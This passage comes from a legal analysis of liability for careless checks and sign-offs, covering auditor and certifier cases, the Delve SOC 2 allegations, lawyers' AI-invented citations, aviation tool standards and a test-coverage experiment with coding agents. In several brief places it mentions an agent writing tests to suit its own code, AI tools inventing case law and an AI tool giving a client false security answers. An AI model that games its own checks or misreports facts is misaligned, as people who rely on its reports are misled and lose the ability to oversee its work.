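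In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked about a client's finances, and the client's bank answered favourably. The client failed and the agency lost about £17,000. The House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a reader with whom they have no contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had given its answer "without responsibility".

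A disclaimer no longer always protects a certifier from liability. In *Smith v Bush* (1989), a surveyor valued a modest house for a mortgage lender and missed a dangerously unsupported chimney. The buyer, who had paid for the valuation through the lender, recovered damages even though the paperwork disclaimed liability. The House of Lords held the disclaimer unreasonable, partly because the surveyor knew that buyers of such houses rarely commission a second survey.

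The purpose of a report also limits who can sue over it. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), an electronics company's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that the company had made a loss. Caparo had bought more shares after reading the accounts and then taken over the company. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care, because the law requires company audits so that shareholders can supervise the managers, not so that investors can decide what to buy.

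### Safety checks and physical injury

If a careless check leads to physical harm, the injured person may not need to have read anything. Section 324A of the Second Restatement covers someone who agrees to perform a service for another and should recognise that it is necessary to protect third parties. If they perform it carelessly, they are liable for the resulting physical harm in any of three situations:

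- their carelessness increased the risk;
- they had taken over a duty that their client owed to the injured person;
- the client or the injured person relied on the service.

In 1967 a federal court in Delaware applied this rule to Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that had approved the design of a fire extinguisher. The extinguisher exploded and injured a man, and the court let the claim against the testing body go ahead. If a manufacturer skips its own tests because an outsider approved the design, it has relied on the outsider, so the third situation can apply even if the victim never noticed the label.

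English courts also treat physical injury differently. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor for a classification society, which certifies ships as seaworthy, let a cracked ship sail after temporary repairs. It sank with cargo worth about $6 million. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo's owners no duty, partly because international rules and insurance already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners. But three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty to a passenger injured when it crashed on a test flight.

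### The TÜV Rheinland breast-implant litigation

The largest test of a certifier's duty to end users began with a fraud by the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years, PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. By the time French regulators stopped sales in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. PIP went into liquidation, so many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified PIP's quality system under EU law.

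TÜV Rheinland answered that its job was to review PIP's documents and procedures, not to test implants, and that PIP had deceived it too. TÜV Rheinland announced its inspections in advance, which let PIP's staff hide the industrial silicone.

A German woman who received breast implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012 sued the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records, but had to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court accepted that certification exists to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected the woman's claim because it found no such evidence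 in her case.

In 2020, however, the same German court held, in a health insurer's case, that patients could in principle recover damages from a certifier that had culpably broken the EU rules, and it sent the case back for further fact-finding. In France, a commercial court in Toulon found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that in 2015, the highest civil court set the reversal aside in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal held TÜV Rheinland liable to many of the women. One argument against TÜV Rheinland was that an inspector who checked PIP's purchase records would have seen that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

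Courts in both countries came to accept that a certifier could owe a duty to people it had never met. They differed on what a careful certifier would have done. EU law has since become stricter and now requires certifiers of medical devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

A testing body that passed the dosing app would face similar questions. It might say that it had agreed only to review the company's test results, not to run the app. The injured user's lawyer would answer that the Omnipod 5 recall should have prompted the body to try a decimal dose anyway.

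### What a SOC 2 report is

American software companies usually show customers a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the standards for these reports, and only a licensed accounting firm may issue one. The report describes a company's controls, such as limits on who can open customer data, and gives the accountant's opinion on them. It can cover security, availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and accurately). For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months.

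The company and the accountant are responsible for different parts of the report. The company describes its system and signs a statement that the description is accurate. The accountant decides what to test, tests it and writes the conclusions.

Dozens of software vendors now sell tools that collect the evidence. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* accepts that these tools help, because they can take data directly from a client's systems so the client doesn't have to send screenshots. But most vendors are not accounting firms and can't give the opinion, so some refer their customers to networks of firms that can. Terry O'Brien, who works at an audit firm and belongs to the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complained in the article about template reports in which only the client's logo changes. The article appeared in February 2026, a month before such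 complaints became a scandal.

### The allegations against Delve

Two MIT students left university to found Delve in 2023. The start-up sells compliance software that it markets as AI-driven, and investors valued it at $300 million. In December 2025 hundreds of its customers received an anonymous email saying that Delve had left a spreadsheet of confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Three months later DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), an analysis of the leaked files. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), DeepDelver is the pseudonym of a former customer.

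DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, that audit firms signed them without real checks, and that Delve's platform offered customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. The platform also let DeepDelver's employer publish a page describing its security as excellent before the employer had done any work.

DeepDelver found one template sentence about security software in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. The most repeated claim, that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, is broader than this finding. The shared sentence suggests a common template, but two honest reports could also share one or many sentences.

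More troubling, DeepDelver says that all 259 Type 2 reports in the leak contained the same test conclusions. Each stated that the auditor could not test how the company communicates changes in key staff, because there had been no significant changes. Each also stated that no customer had left and that there had been no security incidents, with the same word missing from the sentence. If each company independently had a 95% chance of having no significant change in key staff during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be 0.95²⁵⁹, or about one in 590,000. It is very unlikely that anyone reached these conclusions by examining the 259 companies.

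Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company says that it doesn't issue reports. According to Delve, its software gives customers a draft to edit, then independent licensed auditors test the controls, and only those auditors issue the final report and opinion. The company also says that overlapping language is normal because customers adopt standard sets of controls, and that its ready-made minutes and policies were only starting points. In an earlier email to customers, Delve's chief executive had described the leaked files as drafts.

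If the files were only drafts, the final reports might contain different results, and the leak isn't enough to tell whether they do. But using a standard set of controls doesn't explain why the findings were standard too, and a draft written before the auditor has tested anything should have no findings. The final reports and the auditors' working papers would show whether anyone replaced the draft findings.

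Delve's tone changed within days, when its chief executive, Kaushik, apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He wrote that Delve had grown fast and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to", and announced free repeat audits, the removal of some audit firms from Delve's network and a halt to any automation that touches audit work. He also maintained that the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal its files. How someone obtained the files has little bearing on whether they are genuine. The Tech reports that the start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which one founder described as "parting ways".

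DeepDelver's account also reflects badly on the customers. According to DeepDelver, its own employer knowingly adopted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when an AI tool gave a prospective client false answers about the employer's security. A client deceived like this would have a good claim against the employer, whatever the auditor did. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) similarly warns that liability may rest with companies that relied on flawed certifications.

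### The LiteLLM malware and the Texas lawsuit

Days after the post appeared, attackers targeted one of Delve's reported customers, LiteLLM, whose widely used program lets developers reach many AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026 they published two malicious versions of the program, which stayed online for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). These versions were designed to steal passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them.

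LiteLLM's website advertised certification for SOC 2 and the international security standard ISO 27001. According to TechInformed, TechCrunch reported Delve's role in that certification two days after the attack. The known cause of the attack has nothing to do with an audit, although many people connected the two stories. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, trace the attack to Trivy, a compromised security scanner that LiteLLM ran during its release process. The scanner could read LiteLLM's publishing passwords because every step of the process shared one environment. GitLab's *Two LiteLLM versions published containing credential harvesting malware* (2026) gives the same origin.

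To hold an auditor liable for the attack, a claimant would have to show that a careful audit would have reported the exposed passwords, and that LiteLLM would then have protected them or the claimant would have stopped using the software. That may be hard, because the SOC 2 criteria are general and a competent auditor might have examined other controls. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that it obtained a new report through another vendor, Vanta, and an independent auditor.

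One lawsuit tries to connect Delve with the losses. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train AI models, disclosed on 31 March that the LiteLLM attack had affected it. Heidi White and Kristen Beltran sued Mercor, LiteLLM's owner and Delve in a federal court in Texas, on behalf of everyone in their position. ComplianceHub reports that the plaintiffs accuse Delve of fabricating at least 494 reports, including LiteLLM's, and treat LiteLLM's move to Vanta as a tacit admission that its certifications were inadequate. As of April, no court had found any of the defendants liable. The move to Vanta is weak evidence that the certifications were inadequate, since a company whose certifications had become controversial would want new ones even if the old ones were sound.

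The claimants will also struggle to prove reliance. Mercor was not Delve's customer, and people who gave Mercor their personal details are unlikely to have read LiteLLM's SOC 2 report. They could argue that Mercor relied on it for them, but section 552 requires claimants to have relied on the report themselves. Section 324A allows claims based on someone else's reliance, but only for physical harm, which does not include data theft.

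### How the accountants' institute responded

The AICPA responded through peer review, in which accountants from one firm periodically inspect another firm's work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes guidance the institute issued in May 2026. It does not name Delve or make any finding about it. Carl Mayes, the institute's head of firm quality, said some firms were "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms" instead of exercising their own judgement.

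Under the guidance, identical work for different clients breaches professional standards. An accountant has to identify each client's risks and design tests for them. A payroll company and a photo-sharing app have different risks, so if both files contain the same risk assessment, sample sizes and test procedures, the accountant has probably not considered at least one client's risks. Reviewers call such an engagement "nonconforming", meaning it fell short of the standards in at least one material respect. An engagement can be nonconforming even if the client's security is excellent.

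A reviewer can't detect copying from a single file, because a copied report looks reasonable on its own. Under the guidance, reviewers should therefore ask how the firm uses outside platforms and whether it finishes engagements implausibly fast. If the answers are worrying, the reviewer will often compare about five SOC 2 files from different partners with each other and with the previous year's reports.

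The sanctions are mostly corrective. Nonconforming work makes the firm's own peer review more likely to record a deficiency, which prospective clients may ask about. The firm may have to change its quality controls or pay an outsider to review completed engagements. A state accountancy board, which licenses accountants, can go further and suspend or revoke a licence. None of this compensates a customer who relied on a bad report, so supporters of certifier liability regard peer review as useful evidence for a claim, not a replacement for one.

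### An audit is not a guarantee

Negligence law already allows for the objection, which auditors often raise, that a report gives only reasonable assurance. Auditors test samples, they have limited time, and a determined client can deceive them, as PIP did. A claimant has to prove that the auditor was careless, and a defect that survived a competent audit doesn't prove that.

The objection is much weaker when the auditor misdescribes its own work. An audit report contains an opinion about the client, which may be reasonable but wrong, and statements about what the auditor did. An auditor who writes "we inspected a sample of 25 changes" and inspected none has made a false statement that bad luck cannot explain. Under *Ultramares*, a jury could treat that as fraud, and the auditor would lose the protection Cardozo gave to auditors who were honest but careless.

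Cardozo's worry about unlimited liability is harder to answer. Suppose an auditor charges $10,000 for a report on the payment service, and 500 shops rely on it and lose $20,000 each. Their losses total $10 million, a thousand times the fee. Few small firms would accept that risk, and those that did would charge more or examine only the safest clients. California's Supreme Court gave similar reasons in *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992) when it refused to let every foreseeable reader sue for negligence. The court added that the client controls the accounts and that a sophisticated lender can commission its own check.

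Both sides have some historical support. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 and blamed the cost of lawsuits, although many of those suits concerned poor audits. But New Jersey companies still found auditors throughout the twelve years when any foreseeable business reader of an audit could sue the auditor.

Section 552 seems a fair compromise for financial loss, because an auditor knows before setting its fee roughly whom it may have to compensate. Auditors can narrow the group further with a reliance letter, which lets a named reader rely on a report up to an agreed sum, often for a fee. A bank lending $5 million would think that worth paying for, but the florist would probably never hear of reliance letters.

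### An AI-drafted audit of the payment service

Suppose the payment company had hired an accounting firm before the release. The firm's AI system read the company's documents and the coding agent's test results, then drafted a report stating that the firm had tested retries and found no duplicate charges. A partner signed it that afternoon. The company's sales team sent the report to a shop, which chose the service because of it and later lost $20,000.

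The shop first needs to identify a false statement in the report about what went wrong. Many SOC 2 reports cover security but not processing integrity, and a report on who can open customer data contains no statement about double charges, however carelessly it was prepared. This report does mention retries, so the shop can continue with its claim.

The shop would then have to show that the auditor owed it a duty. SOC 2 reports are restricted to readers who know enough about the system to understand them, and the standard wording usually lists prospective customers among those readers. That helps the shop under section 552, because the auditor can hardly deny knowing what the report was for. In New York, the shop might also need some direct contact with the auditor, such as a reply to a question. An English court would probably distinguish *Caparo* because this report was meant to help customers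 choose a supplier, but it would also look closely at any disclaimer.

Carelessness is the easiest part to prove, because the auditor accepted the builder's test results and called them its own work. The auditor might reply that a sensible shop would have recognized the report as boilerplate. A large retailer with a security team might lose on that point, but a florist probably would not.

If the shop wins, it can recover what it lost by relying on the report, though not the profits it had hoped to make from the payment service. The exclusion and cap in the payment company's terms would not normally apply, because the auditor is not a party to them. The shop could therefore recover lost business from the auditor even when it could not recover it from the payment company, which released the defect. Supporters of private allocation would object that this lets the shop avoid terms it had accepted.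 The shop would answer that it accepted the cap partly because an auditor had told it that the risk was small.

A shop that chose the service on price and never opened the report has no such claim, and neither do the shoppers. But section 324A could make a testing body liable for the injury to the dosing app's user if the app company released the app because the testing body had passed it, even if the user had never heard of the testing body.

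## Whether a named professional or the organisation should answer

If an audit is careless, the accounting firm can be made to pay damages and the partner who signed it can lose their professional licence. The engineer who approved the payment service has no such licence. Some people think a qualified person should sign off each important software release and be held personally responsible for a careless check, as the partner is. Others think such a signature mostly gives the company someone to blame, and that responsibility belongs with the people who set the budget and the deadline.

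Structural engineering shows the appeal of having a named professional sign for the work. In July 1981 two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. In the original design, both hung from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator changed this so that the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The fabricator's drawings carried the engineering firm's stamp, but nobody at the firm had calculated whether the new connections would hold. The firm's engineers said that fabricators customarily designed such connections, but Missouri revoked two engineers' licences, and an appeal court upheld the decision in 1988.

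Those engineers had relied on a check that nobody had done, much like the engineer who saw sixty green ticks. Supporters of requiring a licensed engineer's signature expect someone who could lose their career to check more carefully and to find it easier to refuse. A manager who wants to release on Friday can talk an employee out of a doubt, but can't sign in the licensed engineer's place.

Software has only a weak equivalent of a licensed professional's signature. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, lets only humans add the "Signed-off-by" line to a contribution, and makes them responsible for reviewing any AI-written code in it. But the line mainly certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code, and no licensing board oversees the people who sign.

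### Professional negligence and software malpractice

Professional negligence, often called malpractice in the United States, is negligence judged by the standards of the defendant's profession. A court compares what a pharmacist did with what a competent pharmacist would have done, and usually needs another pharmacist to explain that standard as an expert witness.

American courts have mostly declined to extend malpractice liability to software. In *Chatlos v. National Cash Register* (1979), a company sued because its new computer system did much less than the seller had promised, and it asked a federal court to recognise "computer malpractice". The judge refused, reasoning that an activity does not attract greater liability just because it is technically complex and important to business. The buyer recovered damages for breach of warranty instead. Later courts have often pointed out that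 programmers need no licence or particular education, and that no professional body can stop them from working. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013, but dropped it in 2019 after only 81 people had taken it.

A few courts have disagreed. In 1986 an Indiana appeals court compared a business that hires a programmer to a client who consults a lawyer. Programmers who aren't liable for malpractice can still be liable for ordinary negligence, so the dispute is about which standard of care a court should apply to them.

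Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, argues in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that courts have been looking at the wrong features when deciding whether malpractice law applies. He thinks it suits work that society needs, that can do severe harm, and for which nobody can define a single correct method, and that software development fits this description. In malpractice cases, courts ask whether the defendant followed the customs of competent practitioners. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Choi was more doubtful that this approach suits people who build AI models, partly because their work was not yet as essential.

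Supporters of a signature may not like a consequence of his argument, since professional status often protects the defendant. The tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper* lost even though most of their industry did without radios, whereas a doctor who followed accepted practice has traditionally had a good defence in American courts. If software engineers gained the same status, the engineer at the payment company could call expert witnesses to testify that competent colleagues also approve releases when the tests pass. A signature would therefore make checking stricter only if the profession first agreed on what a competent reviewer does.

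### Negligence with AI and without it

English law already applies a professional standard to lawyers, accountants, surveyors, architects and clinicians who use AI. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects professionals to investigate an AI system before they use it for clients, check that it has been tested enough for the task, and be able to explain broadly how it works. A professional who does not oversee its output is "likely to be found negligent". Clyde & Co add that someone who doesn't understand a tool will struggle to show they used it with reasonable care.

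A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* gives the taskforce's three examples: a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is extremely good at finding tumours, an auditor who samples by hand from a huge number of similar transactions when AI could have searched them all for fraud, and a solicitor who never mentions that software could help to review a very large set of documents. In each case a court would ask what a competent member of the profession would have done, as it would with any other tool.

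The two rules are more compatible than they may seem. A pharmacist may be careless to check the dosing app by typing in thirty doses if a cheap tool could have tried thirty thousand, but may also be careless to run the tool and sign without looking at what it tried.

The professional standard doesn't guarantee that an injured person gets compensated. Clyde & Co describe a clinician who reasonably relies on an AI tool that turns out to be wrong. The clinician was not negligent, so a claim against them fails, and the patient has to pursue whoever developed or supplied the tool. If the tool is pure software, the patient probably can't rely on strict liability. The firm advises clinicians to record why they used a tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient, and why they agreed with it. A software reviewer could similarly record which inputs they tried and why they thought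 those were enough.

### Lawyers who signed invented citations

Most of the decisions about people who signed AI work without checking it concern court filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, and *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put it at 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, which Charlotin attributes largely to better AI tools. A British tracker, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), lists 100 confirmed or suspected cases. Charlotin's figures include people who represented themselves, and neither count can include inventions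 that nobody noticed.

On 22 January 2026, Richard Rollo, a partner at the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, signed a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery in a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. Five days later the other side told the court that the brief contained invented quotations and cited earlier decisions for propositions they did not support. The next day Rollo admitted that he had used AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. He attributed this to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept false descriptions of the cases. He then complained that his opponents should have discussed the errors with him before telling the judge.

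In July the judge, Lori Will, ordered Rollo and the firm to explain why she should not sanction them. Her order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), describes a lawyer's signature as a certification to the court that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law, as far as a reasonable inquiry can establish. Will held that a lawyer can't delegate that inquiry to a paralegal, let alone to an AI program. The court's rules also make a law firm jointly responsible for its partners' violations unless there are "exceptional circumstances". She therefore asked Rollo who had typed the prompts and who had checked the citations, and asked the firm for its AI policies and training records.

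According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running a trial of the tool he had used, which the firm had not approved for general use. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying it himself. On 13 November, Will ordered him to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because its written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 of its employees had completed training before he filed the brief. Rollo accepted full responsibility.

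Treating a policy and a training course as exceptional is slightly odd, since a court might expect both from any large firm. The result also gives firms a reason to write strict rules, because a stricter rule places the fault more clearly on whoever breaks it. Placing the fault on Rollo seems fair, because he knew the tool's risks better than almost anyone at the firm and could have opened the decisions he cited. A junior lawyer with the same policy and no time to follow it would deserve more sympathy.

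Other courts have divided responsibility differently. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that made the law firms as well as their lawyers pay for the work of finding the fabrications. In a Kansas patent case, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT without checking its output paid $5,000 of a $12,000 total, according to ip fray's *Patent lawyers slapped with $12,000 fine for AI-generated submissions*. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but fined only two. The third, local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors, as Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports. So judges consider how much chance a lawyer had to check and how honestly the lawyer behaved afterwards.

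These decisions are an imperfect model for software. A lawyer can check a case in minutes against a law report that is independent of the AI that wrote the brief. An engineer with sixty passing tests has to notice that a necessary test is missing, and has no similar reference to check against. Sanctions are also small and exist mainly to protect the courts, so a shop that lost $20,000 would gain nothing if the engineer were fined $2,500.

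### What aviation would ask of an AI tester

Aviation relies less on one person's signature. Regulators accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sets more objectives for software whose failure could do more harm, and requires someone other than the developer to verify more of them.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that require independence |
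|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

Independence here means that someone other than the author does the verification, or that a tool does an equivalent job. That person can be a close colleague. Testers have to derive their tests from the requirements, include abnormal inputs, and then look for parts of the program the tests did not reach. An agent that wrote tests to suit its own code would not be following this method, even if every test passed.

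A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools. A company has to qualify a tool that replaces or reduces a required check if nobody verifies the tool's output. If an engineer checks each AI-written test against the requirements, the agent needs no qualification. If nobody reads the tests, the company has to state exactly what the tool should do, show that it does so in the setting where the company will use it, and control which version is used. For software at the two highest levels, the evidence has to be stronger if the company also uses the tool's results to justify skipping other checks.

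The requirements are much stricter if the agent writes code for the aircraft and nobody verifies that either. At Level A, the tool's developer would need evidence about as rigorous as that for the flight software, tracing the tool's behaviour back to written requirements. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a large language model, which learned most of its behaviour from data.

An AI test writer might still qualify for a narrow job. Even the best agent in the study by Egashira and colleagues missed too many faults for "finds the errors in this program" to be an accurate description of what the tool does. But a company could test whether an agent tries every number format that each input field accepts. It could plant faults, such as a dropped decimal point, in sample programs and count how many the agent's tests exposed.

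The company would need a lot of runs, because an agent can respond differently each time. An agent that misses the fault in one run out of twenty has a 60% chance of catching it in all of the first ten runs (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). To be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 successful runs in a row, and it would have to start again when the supplier changed the model. The earlier edition of the standard, DO-178B, accepted only tools that always give the same output for the same input. It might be easier to have the agent write an ordinary program that generates the number formats, then qualify that program.

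App developers have no duty to follow aviation standards, and most couldn't afford to. But the rule about tools would be useful anywhere. It requires that either someone competent reads the tests or the company has evidence that nobody needs to.

### The reviewer as a crumple zone

The best-known name for the case against the signature is the "moral crumple zone", a term from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that people in automated systems can do the reverse, protecting the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame for a failure, even when they had little control over what happened.

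One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. They then reduced the emergency cooling. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, but whoever designed the panel had given them a light that did not show the valve's actual position. The engineer's sixty green ticks were misleading in a similar way.

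Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary for the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, calls the person in this position a "liability sponge". Htin's main example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the safety driver was streaming a television show. Uber settled with the family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Htin argues that people reliably lose attention when they watch a system that nearly always works, so a law that requires them to step in when it fails is "effectively mandating a breach of duty".

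Federal investigators blamed the driver's distraction, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. A few months before the crash, the company had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. A second person might have noticed the distraction, and the driver had no say in the decision to reduce the crew.

Htin's argument is weaker for code review than for driving, because a safety driver has seconds to react, while a reviewer can spend an hour on a change if the employer allows it. Htin also discusses clinicians who can't verify an AI's finding because the pattern is invisible to human eyes, but anyone can type ".5" into an app and read the number that appears. A software reviewer is a crumple zone mainly when the company withholds the time, information or authority to do the job.

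In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Thode and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 developers at five companies, who typically spent about three hours a week reviewing code. Almost half expected to spend more time on reviews in five years, and many expected AI to produce much more of the code. One doubted that AI could both write and review code, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Dorner and colleagues conclude that people remain formally accountable while it becomes less clear who has the authority to judge the code. Their evidence is what developers expect to happen, and those expectations could easily be wrong.

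### Duties on the people who run the company

Critics of the signature want the law to look at how the company arranged the review. Htin proposes that the law should treat a company as negligent if it puts a person in charge of checking an AI system without designing the job so that they can do it. The company would have to train its reviewers on how the system fails as well as how it works. It might also have to slow them down, for example by having them write down their own view before they see the system's output.

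The most basic requirement is enough time to review. If a reviewer has three hours a week to check forty changes from an agent, each gets four and a half minutes. A manager can work this out in advance, so a claimant's lawyer could fairly call a careless approval under those conditions the manager's decision. The company would have to produce fewer changes, pay for more reviewers or decide openly which changes can skip human review.

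Separating the builder from the verifier is also a decision for management. For example, when GitHub launched its coding agent in May 2025, it announced that the developer who asks the agent for a change can't approve it. That rule would not have protected the payment service, because a second engineer would have seen the same sixty ticks from the same agent. A better policy would also require somebody else to write or choose some of the tests.

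The company should keep records of the specification, the model version, the tests and what the reviewer looked at, much as accountants must document an audit. Good records protect a careful reviewer as well as the company, since they can show that the reviewer asked for another week and didn't get it.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop a release. Software reviewers once had something close to this. According to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026), a trained moderator led the inspections that Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in the 1970s, and nothing could pass until someone had verified every correction. Later teams gave up much of that rigour for speed. The paper proposes bringing back approval points that humans control, with AI agents doing more of the preparation. A company could let an executive overrule the reviewer only in writing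 and under the executive's own name, so that the signature belongs to the person who made the decision.

Directors of American companies have a personal duty to oversee major risks. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the *Caremark* decision of 1996 requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting such risks and to pay attention to the reports. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let shareholders sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board allegedly had no process for monitoring food safety, the most important risk for an ice-cream company. Accurate dosing is at least as important for a company that sells a dosing app.

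This duty is a weak source of compensation. Shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness, and any damages normally go to the company. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a similar lawsuit ended with the directors' insurers paying $237.5 million to Boeing, not to the families of the dead. Law360's *Operational AI Washing* notes that no final Delaware decision has yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. The duty may still help prevent harm, because a board may discover that nobody checks the doses when it has to ask who does.

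### The pharmacist who signed off the dosing app

Suppose the app company employs a pharmacist to sign off each release. The pharmacist has a week, a phone with the new version on it and a contract that lets them stop the release. They sign after reading a report that all the tests passed.

A court would probably find this careless. For years, American hospitals have told staff to write "0.5" and never ".5", because people overlook the decimal point and give ten times the dose. A programmer might not think of this, but a competent pharmacist would be expected to. Typing ".5" into the phone would have taken a few seconds. The strongest argument for a professional signature is that the company needed someone with exactly this knowledge, and by signing, that person told everyone they had used it.

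Suppose the same pharmacist receives the report at four on a Friday, along with thirty others. They have no copy of the app, and the release will go ahead on Monday whatever they say. Their signature adds almost nothing to the user's safety, and most of the fault lies with the managers who designed the job. The pharmacist still bears some blame, because a professional who can't check something can decline to certify it. A regulator might reasonably issue them a warning for signing, but treating them as the cause of the injury would be unfair.

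The company owes the injured user damages whether the pharmacist was careless or its own arrangements were. Whether the pharmacist or the managers were more at fault mostly affects what happens afterwards, such as who loses a job or a licence. The two views are therefore compatible if the organisation compensates the injured person and the professional answers to the regulator for what they had the time, knowledge and authority to check.

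The company could try to make the pharmacist reimburse it. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover damages from a lorry driver whose careless reversing had injured a colleague. The employer's insurer had brought the claim in the employer's name. The decision alarmed employers and unions, and British insurers agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A company that wanted honest reviews could put a similar promise in its reviewers' contracts.

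An outside consultant would be in a different position, because a company is not usually liable for an independent contractor's carelessness. The user could sue the consultant directly for the physical injury. This might help if the app company had run out of money, since many professionals carry liability insurance. Before selling the policy, an insurer would want to know how much time the consultant had for each release and whether anyone could overrule a refusal to sign.

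## How much a careful check would have caught

The pharmacist, the auditor and the company that released the dosing app can each defend against a negligence claim by arguing that a careful check would also have missed the defect. If they are right, nobody was careless, and under a negligence rule the injured user bears the loss. If an easy check catches nearly every defect of this kind, a claimant can usually find someone who skipped it. But if even a good check misses half of them, negligence law leaves many people uncompensated, which strengthens the case for strict liability or insurance.

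Once a defect is known, it is hard to judge whether a careful check would have caught it. Experiments help by measuring how often checkers find faults when nobody has told them where to look.

### The Sion and April experiment

In October 2026 Sion and April compared a coding agent's own tests with those of a separate verifier. They used three small Python services. One stored documents and took payments, one booked rooms and one lent out equipment. Each had a specification of ten requirements and a correct reference program. The researchers wrote the first service themselves and had models from Mistral and Qwen write the other two, so the results would not depend only on faults the researchers had designed. The three services had 46 seeded faults in total, each a small edit that left the reference program passing a few basic tests but failing a fuller, hidden set.

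The builder, always Claude Sonnet 5.5, wrote a program and its own tests and revised them for up to five rounds. A verifier that had seen none of this work then wrote tests in two stages. In the first, it worked from the specification alone. In the second, after those tests were frozen, it saw the builder's program and altered versions of it that the tests had failed to catch, so that it could add more tests. The researchers ran the whole procedure five times for each service.

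| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Mean | Correct programs blocked, first count | Correct programs blocked, rescored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
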